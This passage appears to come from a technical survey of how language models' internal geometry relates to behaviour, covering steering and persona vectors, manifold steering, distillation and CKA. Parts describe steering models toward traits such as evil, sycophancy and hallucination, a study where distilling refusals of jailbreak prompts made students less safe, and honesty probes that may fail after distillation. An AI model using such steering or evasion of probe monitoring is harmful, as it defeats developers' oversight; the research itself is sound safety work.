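With $\alpha=0.5$, the activations move from $(3,3)$ to $(4.5,5)$ and the reading rises to 6.7. With $\alpha=-0.5$, they move to $(1.5,1)$ and the reading falls to 1.7. The arithmetic guarantees only that the reading changes, so we need an experiment to find out whether the model writes more candidly.

Adding the fixed reading vector improved accuracy on TruthfulQA only slightly, from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13-billion-parameter model. A second method, called a contrast vector, ran each input under both an honest and a dishonest instruction and used the difference for that input alone. This raised accuracy to 47.9% and 54.0%, but took over three times as much computation. The shift tailored to each input gained roughly three to five times as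 much accuracy as the fixed direction, which counts against the simplest version of the view.

### Persona vectors

Someone still had to write contrasting prompts for every trait until Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this in 2025. They called the resulting directions persona vectors. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews this work as part of a philosophical argument about which parts of a language model, if any, could count as minds.

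Given a trait and a short description of it, a language model writes opposing system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring rubric. *PERSONA* (2026) also uses this pipeline. A typical set, as in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), has five pairs of instructions, 20 questions for extracting the vector, and another 20 for testing it. The target model answers the extraction questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model scores the answers from 0 to 100. *Persona Matters* (2026) discards answers that score below 50 on the intended trait or on coherence. It then averages the activations over each remaining answer and takes the difference between the means for the two kinds of instruction, which gives one vector per layer.

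The choice of contrast affects what the vector means. *Persona Matters* uses a negative prompt that tells the model to show the opposite of the trait, while *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses one that only tells the model to be helpful. A sycophancy vector might therefore run from bluntness to flattery with the first prompt, and from ordinary helpfulness to flattery with the second.

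Chen's team extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, hallucination (making things up), optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Beckmann and Butlin report that adding a persona vector brings out the trait in answers to unrelated questions, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. The effect is strongest in a narrow band of middle layers and almost absent in late ones. They infer that a persona vector acts early, selecting among many ways of responding that the model has already learned. Chen's team also used the vectors to predict the effects of fine-tuning, a claim that needs separate evidence.

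Most of these experiments covered only a few traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53, from empathy in a clinician to resourcefulness in an agent. It called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was neither. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five did not respond to steering. For the remaining trait, evil, the model would not produce the examples needed to extract a vector.

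The largest gains came in hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, traits that developers try to train out. A trait the model already shows strongly has little room to rise, so a small gain doesn't show that its vector has no effect. Subtracting the vector would be a better test. Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, and some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other. Those traits can't have fully independent directions, at least at the strengths tested.

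A direction can help one model benefit from another's experience, provided that researchers compute it from the recipient's own activations. In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the text of a stronger model's successful and failed attempts at computer tasks through smaller models. They turned the differences in each smaller model's activations into a steering vector, then added it before every response. Qwen3.6-27B went from completing 30 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 to completing 35, with no change to its weights. Two other models gained five and six tasks. Completing these tasks is a skill rather than a behavioural property, and the attempts came from the same benchmark, but the result shows that a direction need not come from instructions about character.

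### Why an intervention is stronger evidence than a probe

Later layers may never use the information a probe finds, but if changing only the activations changes the behaviour, those layers must be responding to the change. *Representation Engineering* used both tests to compare several directions for utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is for the people in it. The direction found by logistic regression, a standard kind of linear probe, was the best at classifying new situations, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best overall.

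Probes can find useless directions because they use anything that separates the examples. If flattering answers also tend to be longer, a sycophancy probe may partly be measuring length. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) faced this problem in a model that controls a robot arm. A probe could tell from the activations whether the gripper was touching its target, with 91.3% accuracy. But contact normally comes at a particular stage of the task, so the probe might have been reading the stage. The researchers moved the object in simulation to cause contact too early or break it unexpectedly, and the probe still did well above chance. This rules out the stage as the full explanation, but showing that the robot's behaviour depends on the direction would require changing the activations.

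Steering shows that a model can respond to a direction, but not that the model ordinarily uses that direction to produce the behaviour, because a large push can give activations values they never take in normal use. Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model ordinarily uses it. In the utility experiments, one direction both classified situations and steered the model well, yet removing it caused no noticeable loss. A developer who monitored only that direction could miss a change in behaviour that didn't depend on it.

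### Uneven results

Steering also fails more often than its average results suggest. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about a different behaviour or attitude. It compared the model's raw scores for the two answers with and without steering. On average the vectors moved the model towards the intended answer, but for about a third of questions they moved it away. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the question sets.

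Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, and none clearly outperformed the others. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, which is close to a right angle, yet they performed similarly. A behaviour may therefore have several directions that work about equally well, or equally badly, rather than a single one.

Traits also differ in how strongly steering can bring them out. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, measured this while keeping the text's average coherence score at 75 out of 100 or higher. They compared ordinary persona-vector steering with a learned controller, which adjusts its steering to the model's current activations. The table gives the highest trait scores, also out of 100.

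| Trait and method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, fixed vector | 63.6 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| Sycophancy, learned controller | 90.5 | 87.2 | 94.4 |
| Hallucination, fixed vector | 57.3 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| Hallucination, learned controller | 91.9 | 88.1 | 94.8 |
| Evil, fixed vector | 4.7 | 3.3 | 21.2 |
| Evil, learned controller | 43.0 | 71.5 | 68.9 |

A single direction did slightly better than the controller, the more flexible method, for sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen. It had almost no effect on evil in two of the three models, although the controller's results show that changing the activations can produce the trait in coherent text. The controller also learned from example responses, so some of its advantage may come from better training data.

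Part of the trouble with fixed steering vectors may come from computing them as a difference of means. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports results on the persona-vector traits at a coherence of 80. In Llama-3.1-8B, a difference-of-means vector scored 49.8, the best constant vector found by other methods scored 89.0, and steering that varied with the context to imitate the effect of a prompt scored 99.1. A better choice of direction therefore removed most of the shortfall in that model. In Qwen2.5-7B, no other constant vector beat the difference of means, which scored 74.8, while the varying method scored 87.2.

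### Predicting where steering will work

Braun and colleagues found that they could partly predict these failures from the examples used to build a vector. If $d_i$ is the difference in activations for pair $i$, the directional agreement is the average cosine between the pairs and the steering vector:

$$\bar c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v^\top d_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}.$$

In the invented sycophancy example, the three cosines are 1.00, 0.96 and 0.97, so the agreement is 0.98. Another trait could have the differences $(8,-1)$, $(-4,7)$ and $(5,6)$. Their mean is also $(3,4)$, so the steering vector is the same, but the cosines are 0.50, 0.40 and 1.00, and the agreement is only 0.63. The vector describes the third pair well and the other two poorly. Higher agreement went with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

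Steering also worked better when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this idea and several others on six models and 38 datasets of personality traits, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the group means divided by the total spread within the groups:

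$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}.$$

The trace $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ adds up a group's variance in every activation. In the sycophancy example, the ratio is $25/2=12.5$. If the other invented trait starts from the same candid answers, its ratio is about 0.5, even though its means are just as far apart.

Across the real models, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the answers, which accounts for a little under 60% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 when controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Directional agreement predicted the shift nearly as well. An estimate of the dimension of the cloud of differences predicted it poorly, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.39.

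Bhattarai and Alhanai then built artificial activations with a known feature direction. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction, but only weakly with the number of other active features. This suggests that steering often fails because the examples give a poor estimate of the right direction. But the artificial data were built with a right direction, so they can't be used to distinguish a badly estimated direction from a trait that has no single direction. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, favours the second explanation, that one constant vector is too simple for many behaviours.

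These are real forecasts in the sense that the researchers computed the geometry from one half of each dataset and measured steering on the other. But both halves contained the same kind of questions, and the researchers predicted whether an intervention would succeed, not whether a trait would persist without one.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) gives another reason why steering can backfire, based on how sensitive the model's behaviour is to small changes in the vector. Let $L(s)$ be a loss that measures the behaviour when we add the vector $s$. For a small change $\epsilon$,

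$$L(s+\epsilon)\approx L(s)+\nabla L(s)^\top\epsilon+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^\top H\,\epsilon,$$

where the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives. Sharp directions are those in which $H$ is largest, so a tiny step can cause large and erratic changes. Steering along them pushed behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition.

Removing the sharp part from a steering vector typically shortened it by less than 3%, and its cosine with the original stayed above 0.974. But the curvature along the vector fell by a median factor of four. Two vectors can therefore point in almost the same direction even though the model responds much more predictably to one than to the other.

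### Following a curve

A straight path between two weekdays can pass through a region that doesn't correspond to any day. Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, and we want to move its answer gradually from Monday to Thursday. The straight path cuts across the circle, and its midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. The shorter path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

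Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface inside a larger space. The test questions were about weekdays and months, which form loops, and letters and ages, which form open sequences. A typical question was what day comes four days after Monday.

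They took activations from layer 28 and reduced them to 64 dimensions. Then they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave a point for each day, month, letter or age, and fitted a smooth curve through the points. They did the same with the model's output probabilities. Before fitting that curve, they took square roots of the probabilities, so that straight-line distance became a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Hellinger distance:

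$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert\sqrt p-\sqrt q\rVert.$$

The output curve exists because the model gives some probability to neighbouring answers. When the answer is Friday, it also gives a little probability to Thursday and Saturday.

They then replaced the model's activations with 50 successive points on a path from one answer to another, for every pair of answers, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Linear steering used a straight line between the two average activations, $(1-t)h_0+th_1$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. Manifold steering interpolated between positions $u_0$ and $u_1$ along the fitted curve $s$, giving $s((1-t)u_0+tu_1)$.

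Probability moved through the neighbouring answers in order along the curve, but it jumped along the straight line, where unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any individual answer. The researchers measured this by adding up how far the outputs were from the curve of normal outputs over the whole path. Lower values mean the outputs were more like the model's normal ones.

| Task | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path | Distance correlation, curved | Distance correlation, straight |
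|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

On average, the straight paths strayed 2.8 times as far. The last two columns compare distances between answers in the activations with distances along the output curve. Distances along the activation curve matched those along the output curve almost perfectly in three of the four tasks, while straight-line distances matched less well in every task.

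The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations lay closer to the fitted curve than a straight path did. On a score where 1 is a perfect match, they reached 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months and 0.78 for letters, against 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23 for straight paths. The result for ages was weaker, at 0.47 against 0.24.

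Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that representation and behaviour share a geometry, and that researchers steering a model should look for the right geometry rather than the right direction. They found the same pattern when a model learned an unfamiliar arrangement from its prompt. Given a random walk over words assigned to a 5 × 5 grid, the model arranged the words as a curved sheet. The team could then move the model's predictions across the grid without moving them up or down, although straight paths again produced jumps.

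Their last test used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with those along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the "outputs" were probabilities that the team calculated from distances between activations. The frames are better evidence. On a straight path the car blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, while on the curved path it moved smoothly up the hill.

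The language results have limits too. Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where we would expect activations to bear some resemblance to outputs. Both methods also start and finish at the same points, so the curve has an advantage only between them. That advantage matters for making a model slightly less flattering, but may not matter to someone who wants it to be fully candid.

### Do personality traits lie on curves?

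Wurgaft and colleagues didn't test sycophancy, refusal or any other broad trait. The weekdays they studied have a known order, and the model names them directly in its answer. Kinds of flattery have no such order, and flattery emerges over many sentences. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes one obstacle by learning the curved surface from unlabelled data, but researchers still need to show that traits have such surfaces.

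Some evidence suggests that character involves more than one direction. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B, and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important direction, which they called the Assistant Axis, ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. Even 19 directions is a small number for a space with thousands of dimensions, so directions remain a useful way to describe character, as long as the description can include several.

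Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, looked for curvature in how models represent personas. They gave three models about 2,000 personas and tested whether distances between the resulting activations matched similarities in behaviour. Each test compared one persona with two others, one that behaved similarly and one whose behaviour differed at least three times as much. In Llama-3.1-8B, straight-line distance identified the similar persona 62.1% of the time and distance along a fitted curved surface did so 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The gain was consistent across models, but even the curved measure got nearly a third of these fairly easy comparisons wrong. Xu and colleagues also report that steering along the surface gives more coherent intermediate personas, mainly where the surface bends most.

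A trait that varies along a single scale can still need more than one direction. In the robot model, the distance to an object is a single number, but probes found nearly perpendicular directions for short and long distances. When the researchers removed 32 directions for long distances, the model's activations no longer showed how far away a distant object was, but still showed short distances well. If sycophancy worked like this, a vector extracted from gross flattery might fail to distinguish tactful praise from slightly dishonest praise.

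Curvature therefore weakens the claim that a trait is one line through the whole space. But a short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so a fixed vector may work well for small changes from a familiar starting point and badly for larger ones. Measuring a trait with a fixed vector can also mislead. On the weekday circle, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62 on the direction from the centre through Monday, so a model that moved from one to the other would seem unchanged.

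The alternative also brings the directions view closer to the pairwise one. Rotating all the activations would stop a stored steering vector from working, but it wouldn't change any distance along a curve. If those distances control behaviour, researchers should compare models by how each model's representations lie relative to one another. CKA may be the wrong tool for this, because it uses similarities measured straight across the space, and in all of Wurgaft and colleagues' tasks straight-line distances matched behaviour less well than distances along the curve.

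## The view that only the output function carries over

Han objects to both geometric views because distances between activations, whether straight or curved, describe a single layer. A model's behaviour also depends on the later weights that turn those activations into an output, so two networks can have identically arranged activations and give different answers, or have completely different activations and give the same answer to every question. Han concludes that a student acquires a teacher's abilities by matching its output function, and that copying the teacher's geometry isn't enough to transfer them.

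### Rotating a layer and the weights that read it

Suppose a language model is completing the sentence "Your essay is", and its last layer has two activations, (3, 1). To score a possible next word, the output layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. With weights of (2, 1) for "weak" and (1, 3) for "brilliant", the scores are 7 and 6. If these are the only options, "weak" has a probability of 73%.

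Now turn the activations by 90 degrees, and turn the weights with them.

| Version | Activations | Weights for "weak" | Weights for "brilliant" | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 7 and 6 |
| Both turned | (−1, 3) | (−1, 2) | (−3, 1) | 7 and 6 |
| Only activations turned | (−1, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 1 and 8 |

In the second row, every activation and every weight has changed, but the scores haven't. This works for any input and any rotation $Q$, because a rotation followed by its reverse has no effect:

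$$(hQ)(Q^\top W)=hW.$$

Here $h$ is the row of activations and $W$ holds the weights of the layer that takes them as input. Doubling the activations and halving the weights also leaves the scores unchanged. Han groups all the rotated and uniformly rescaled versions of a representation into one equivalence class, and argues that the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one member of the class over another.

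Training a student to copy the teacher's raw activations is therefore a mistake. A student in the second row already has the teacher's output function, but the squared difference between its activations and the teacher's is 20, so training would push it towards the teacher's arbitrary coordinates. Han calls this objective ill-posed because it assigns different penalties to students that behave identically. Using cosine similarity instead doesn't help, because a rotation also changes the directions of the activations.

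CKA avoids this problem because rotation doesn't affect it. But if we rotate the activations for every input as in the third row, CKA stays at 1 even though the model gives "brilliant" a probability of 99.9%. CKA doesn't use the weights applied to the activations, so it can't distinguish the second row from the third. Any other score that is unaffected by rotation and uses only activations has the same limitation.

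### Restoring a damaged model

Han tested the argument on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The student was a copy with random weights in some middle layers. One training procedure only raised the student's CKA with the original at each layer, and another also matched the original's next-token probabilities.

The main measure was perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Han divided the student's perplexity by the teacher's, so a ratio of 1 means the student predicts text as well as the teacher. Top-choice agreement is how often both models rank the same token first.

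Training the student on CKA alone raised its CKA with the teacher from about 0.90 to at least 0.99 on text like the training text, but its perplexity was still 100 to 10,000 times the teacher's, depending on the amount of damage. With 40% of the middle layers damaged, the student's perplexity was 742 times the teacher's, and the two models agreed on only 2% of top choices. Adding the output-matching term lowered the perplexity ratio to 1.01 and raised agreement to 98%.

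To separate the two training signals, Han then put random weights in all 24 layers, keeping only the table that converts tokens to activations and back.

| Training signal | CKA with teacher | Perplexity ratio | Top-choice agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA only | 0.999 | about 3,000,000 | about 0% |
| Outputs only | 0.894 | 1.02 | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 | 92% |

The student with the lowest CKA was the best copy, and its CKA was about the same as that of the damaged models in the first experiment before any repair. A CKA near 0.9 is therefore very weak evidence about whether one of these models works.

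However, the comparison isn't entirely fair to CKA, because Han computed CKA from only the last token of each text but matched outputs at every token. Matching outputs at the last token alone left perplexity more than 700 times the teacher's, close to the 742 times from CKA training, so part of the failure may come from training on so few tokens. Han also ran the comparison on a small two-layer network that classifies points, where this problem doesn't arise. Training on CKA gave 50% agreement with the teacher on a two-class problem, and matching outputs gave nearly 100%. But CKA reached only 0.79, so this experiment doesn't cleanly show that a model can match the teacher's geometry perfectly and still fail to match its function either.

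The larger models in the study, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, have an output layer separate from the table that converts tokens to activations. When Han repaired the Qwen model's damaged layers by output matching but froze its output layer, the perplexity ratio was 2.3. Training the output layer too lowered it to 1.2. That fits the rotation argument, since the repaired layers may end up with coordinates that the old output layer can't use, though the extra trainable weights could also have helped. The Llama model reached a ratio of 1.00 with only 80% top-choice agreement, so two models can predict text equally well and still rank different tokens first a fifth of the time.

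All these students began as damaged copies of their teachers. Han also tested an undamaged student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the separately trained, wider Qwen2.5-1.5B as its teacher. Matching hidden activations alone, through a learned linear map, raised the student's perplexity from 21.15 to over a million in all three runs. Matching outputs alone lowered it slightly, to 20.77, and matching both gave 20.94.

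### Inputs the training text doesn't cover

Even output matching restored the model only on the kinds of text used in training. When Han rebuilt all 24 layers with text from one domain, perplexity in a second domain was about 10,000 times the teacher's. Adding text from the second domain lowered it to about the teacher's level. In the larger models, the same addition lowered second-domain perplexity from 211 to 1.4 times the teacher's for Qwen and from 159 to 1.10 times for Llama.

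The output-function view can forecast only so much, because the full output function covers every possible input but training fixes it only on inputs like those in the corpus. On other inputs, the student's answers depend on how it generalises, which Han attributes to its inductive bias, the tendency of a design to favour some solutions over others. An engineer who knows that a student matches its teacher on clean photographs still has to test it on foggy ones.

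### Transplanting layers

Geometry was more useful for predicting whether a graft would work. Grafting replaces a block of layers in a host model with a block from a donor model. Han made donors by altering layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B to varying degrees, then made 135 grafts into fresh copies of the original. CKA between donor and host at the boundary ranged from 0.31 to 1.00. Han counted a graft as successful if perplexity stayed below twice the host's, and 64% of grafts met that threshold.

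In a random pair of one successful and one failed graft, the successful one had the higher CKA 79% of the time. The Procrustes residual, the difference left after rotating one representation to match the other as closely as possible, separated successes from failures equally well. It better predicted how much a graft damaged the model, with an absolute correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.59 for CKA.

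Grafts with low overlap almost always failed. But grafts of layers 20 and 21 failed even with a CKA of about 1.00, because small mismatches so close to the output cause large changes in it. Han concludes that a graft works only if the two representations occupy overlapping subspaces, but that overlap isn't enough. The donors were altered copies of the host, so the result may not hold for models trained separately. Still, a measurement of geometry predicted whether a function would survive a change, in a paper that argues against copying geometry.

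### How far the argument reaches

The rotation argument is exact for a simple network, but Han describes it as only approximate for transformers, the design used in these language models. Before a transformer layer processes its input, it usually divides the activations by their overall size and then multiplies each one by its own learned factor. Only the multiplication interferes with rotation.

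*QuaRot* (2024), a method for storing language models in fewer bits, gets around this by first absorbing these factors into the neighbouring weights. One can then rotate the activations and adjust the weights without changing any output. *ConQuR* (2026) uses the same technique. But *ARO* (2026) points out that the same rotation must apply to the token embeddings, every layer and the output layer, because all the layers add their results to one running list of activations. The symmetry can still be exact, and being free to choose one rotation for the whole model is enough to make raw coordinates arbitrary.

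A more serious limitation is that Han defines capability as next-token prediction, measured by perplexity and top-choice agreement. Those measures could miss a change in character. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a review is candid or flattering, and the teacher gives the candid word a probability of 80% while the student gives it 20%. The student's perplexity on candid reviews would rise by only 0.14%. A student with a perplexity ratio of 1.01 could have undergone this change and several others of the same size.

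Han also found that a model can predict the next token well and still write poor longer text. In a preliminary test, a damaged Qwen2.5-0.5B (the student) learned to match the outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B (the teacher), and their top choices agreed about 98% of the time when each prediction started from real text. Their predictions differed much more when both continued from text the teacher had written, with a divergence of about 1.25 nats per token. This means the teacher gave its likely tokens roughly 3.5 times as much probability as the student did. The student's own writing was fluent at first but tended to fall into repetition and made-up details. Flattery and honesty usually show up over whole answers, so this gap matters more for behavioural properties than for perplexity.

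### Similar outputs with different internals

If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and both use all the available dimensions, their last-layer representations must be reversible linear transformations of each other. An exact copy of the output function would therefore preserve much of the last layer's geometry. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this guarantee can fail completely when the outputs are very close but not identical.

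The reason is that distillation usually measures closeness with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the differences in log probability between teacher and student, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. Differences among very unlikely answers therefore add almost nothing to the total. Suppose a teacher labels an image "cat", "dog" or "truck" with probabilities of 98%, 1.9% and 0.1%, and a student swaps the last two. The KL divergence is 0.053. If the teacher's probabilities are 99.8%, 0.19% and 0.01%, the same swap gives only 0.0053. In both cases the student has reversed the order of the teacher's second and third answers, and this order affects where the image lies in the last layer.

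Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models in which the KL divergence between the two models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the models grew more confident. The mean canonical correlation between their representations, which is 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other, stayed at about 0.001. They also found a smaller mismatch in real networks. Two ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10, with only two activations in the last layer, had almost equal test losses but a correlation of 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. But the KL divergence between these two networks was over 1, so they performed similarly but did not have nearly identical outputs.

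The follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows the effect in distillation. The teacher classified images of birds into 33 classes, and a linear probe could read features such as crest colour from the teacher's last layer. Students trained with KL divergence classified the birds at least as accurately as the teacher, but probes on these students identified the features at only slightly above the chance rate of about 3%.

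Other students learned to match the teacher's logits, the raw scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. They minimised either the absolute differences or the squared distance

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are the teacher's and student's logits for an input $x$, centred so that they add up to zero. This distance is about 17 for both versions of the cat example, so it doesn't shrink as the teacher grows more confident. Students trained on logits were somewhat less accurate at naming the birds, but they kept far more of the information about their features. With absolute differences, probe accuracy was 17 percentage points below the teacher's.

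Nielsen and colleagues also prove that a small logit distance guarantees similar last-layer representations. KL divergence gives a guarantee only if no answer's probability falls below some minimum $\tau$:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

If the minimum is one in ten thousand, the multiplier is about 3.4 million, so the bound would be useful only if the KL divergence were tiny.

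These results complicate Han's conclusion. Copying the output function means different things under different losses, and the usual loss can discard structure that a probe needs. A developer who monitors a teacher with a linear probe for honesty can't assume that retraining the probe on a distilled student will work, even if the two models nearly always give the same answer. The proofs and experiments cover only the last layer, so they don't show whether the structure survives in earlier layers.

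Two models with the same function can also differ in geometry in a way that affects how they respond to change. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks and found that two networks can have matching representations but different functions, or the same function but different representations. But networks that tolerated random noise in their weights had much less freedom in their representations, which had to suit the task. Fine-tuning also changes weights, though not at random, so geometry might contain information about what will survive fine-tuning that is missing from the current outputs.

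### How CKA can mislead

The shape of the representation can stay the same while the function breaks, as in the rotation example. CKA can also fall sharply while the function stays the same. Take the four inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) from the introduction to CKA, and add a third activation that is $n$ for the first two and $-n$ for the others. If the next layer gives this activation a weight of zero, no output changes. The CKA between the old and new representations is

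$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2n^4}}.$$

At $n=3$ it is 0.08. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a similar result for irrelevant noise, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks with exactly the same function can have a CKA approaching zero.

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers took two identical representations and moved a single input's activations far away in one of them. CKA between the two dropped almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before. The same researchers could also alter several layers to produce CKA scores they had chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the model's function.

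Other measures may track behaviour better than CKA does. The survey describes experiments on the language model BERT and on ResNets in which Procrustes distance generally followed changes in behaviour more closely than CKA did. Procrustes distance also followed the damage caused by Han's grafts more closely. But there is no agreed replacement for CKA, and *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that which networks count as alike often depends on the measure.

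A strict enough definition of similarity guarantees similar function. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity in terms of reconstructing the original input from the representation. If two representations are similar in this sense, they are also similar for any task whose answer the input determines. However, two models that do the same task well can fail this test because they discard different irrelevant details, so using it for forecasting would give many false alarms.

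### Training on structure and outputs together

Pogoncheff and Beyeler have a good reply to the restoration experiments. BIRD keeps the task loss alongside its structure penalty, so the later layers learn to use whatever representation the penalty produces. A student that matched the third row of the rotation example would make wrong predictions, which the task loss would correct.

BIRD is also a problem for the claim that only the output function carries over, because its students became more robust without training on the teacher's outputs. A defender of the claim could reply that the structure penalty changed which output function the student learned. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that a teacher's geometry can affect a student's behaviour on inputs that training didn't cover.

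Han's combined run doesn't settle this. Adding CKA to output matching slightly worsened text prediction, but output matching alone had left almost nothing to recover, and Han didn't test robustness or any other behavioural property in that run. Han recommends combining output matching with a structural term when the geometry itself is worth preserving.

In *Knowledge Distillation through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*, Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) added geometric losses to the distillation of two families of language models, BERT and OPT, and improved classification and instruction-following results by up to two percentage points. Procrustes distance worked better than CKA, and they prove that CKA similarity can be nearly perfect even when the angles between representations differ substantially. The gain is modest, but it contradicts any general rule that matching hidden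 activations adds nothing once a student is learning from the teacher's outputs.

### Copying a teacher's refusals

A student model trained on a teacher's outputs can also fail to learn the behaviour those outputs display. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make three small language models better at refusing harmful requests. They sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts (attempts to get a model to help with something harmful) in ten languages, then fine-tuned the students on its safe responses.

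The test used 3,150 other prompts in ten languages, six of which were absent from the training data. GPT-4o judged whether each response was unsafe. The teacher gave unsafe responses to 3.1% of prompts. The last column shows the students' results after training on simple refusals only.

| Student | Before training | All safe responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
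| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students became less safe in the main run, Gemma by 16.6 percentage points. Repeated runs confirmed the decline in safety for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's was too small to distinguish from chance. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of a small set of added ones gave a similar result, with 19.8% unsafe responses. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

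About a third of the teacher's responses were what Zhang and colleagues call boundary cases, which are safe but discuss the sensitive subject in some detail, for example by handling a risky roleplay carefully. A student might learn from them to engage with harmful requests without learning where the teacher stops. Removing these responses made Llama and Qwen safer than they originally were and reduced the damage to Gemma. But the test contains only harmful requests, so some of the improvement could come from students refusing more requests of every kind.

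This doesn't directly refute Han, because these students saw only one written response to each prompt, while Han's matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A single refusal doesn't show how close the teacher came to complying. But richer outputs may not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues describe concurrent work in which distilling from output scores damaged safety even more than distilling from text.

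The study is a reason to be cautious about forecasting behaviour from training outputs alone. Every student trained on responses from a safer model, so a developer who read them would probably have predicted an improvement. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the students' internal geometry, so we don't know whether it would have given a better forecast.

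## Forecasting robustness and generalisation in image models

Image models allow a more direct test of whether internal geometry can predict behaviour, because researchers have measured the activations of hundreds of networks and then recorded how they handled new images. Pogoncheff and Beyeler took this approach to teacher networks, asking which robust ones would pass on the most robustness through BIRD, their method of training a student to match a teacher's pairwise structure.

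### Choosing a teacher

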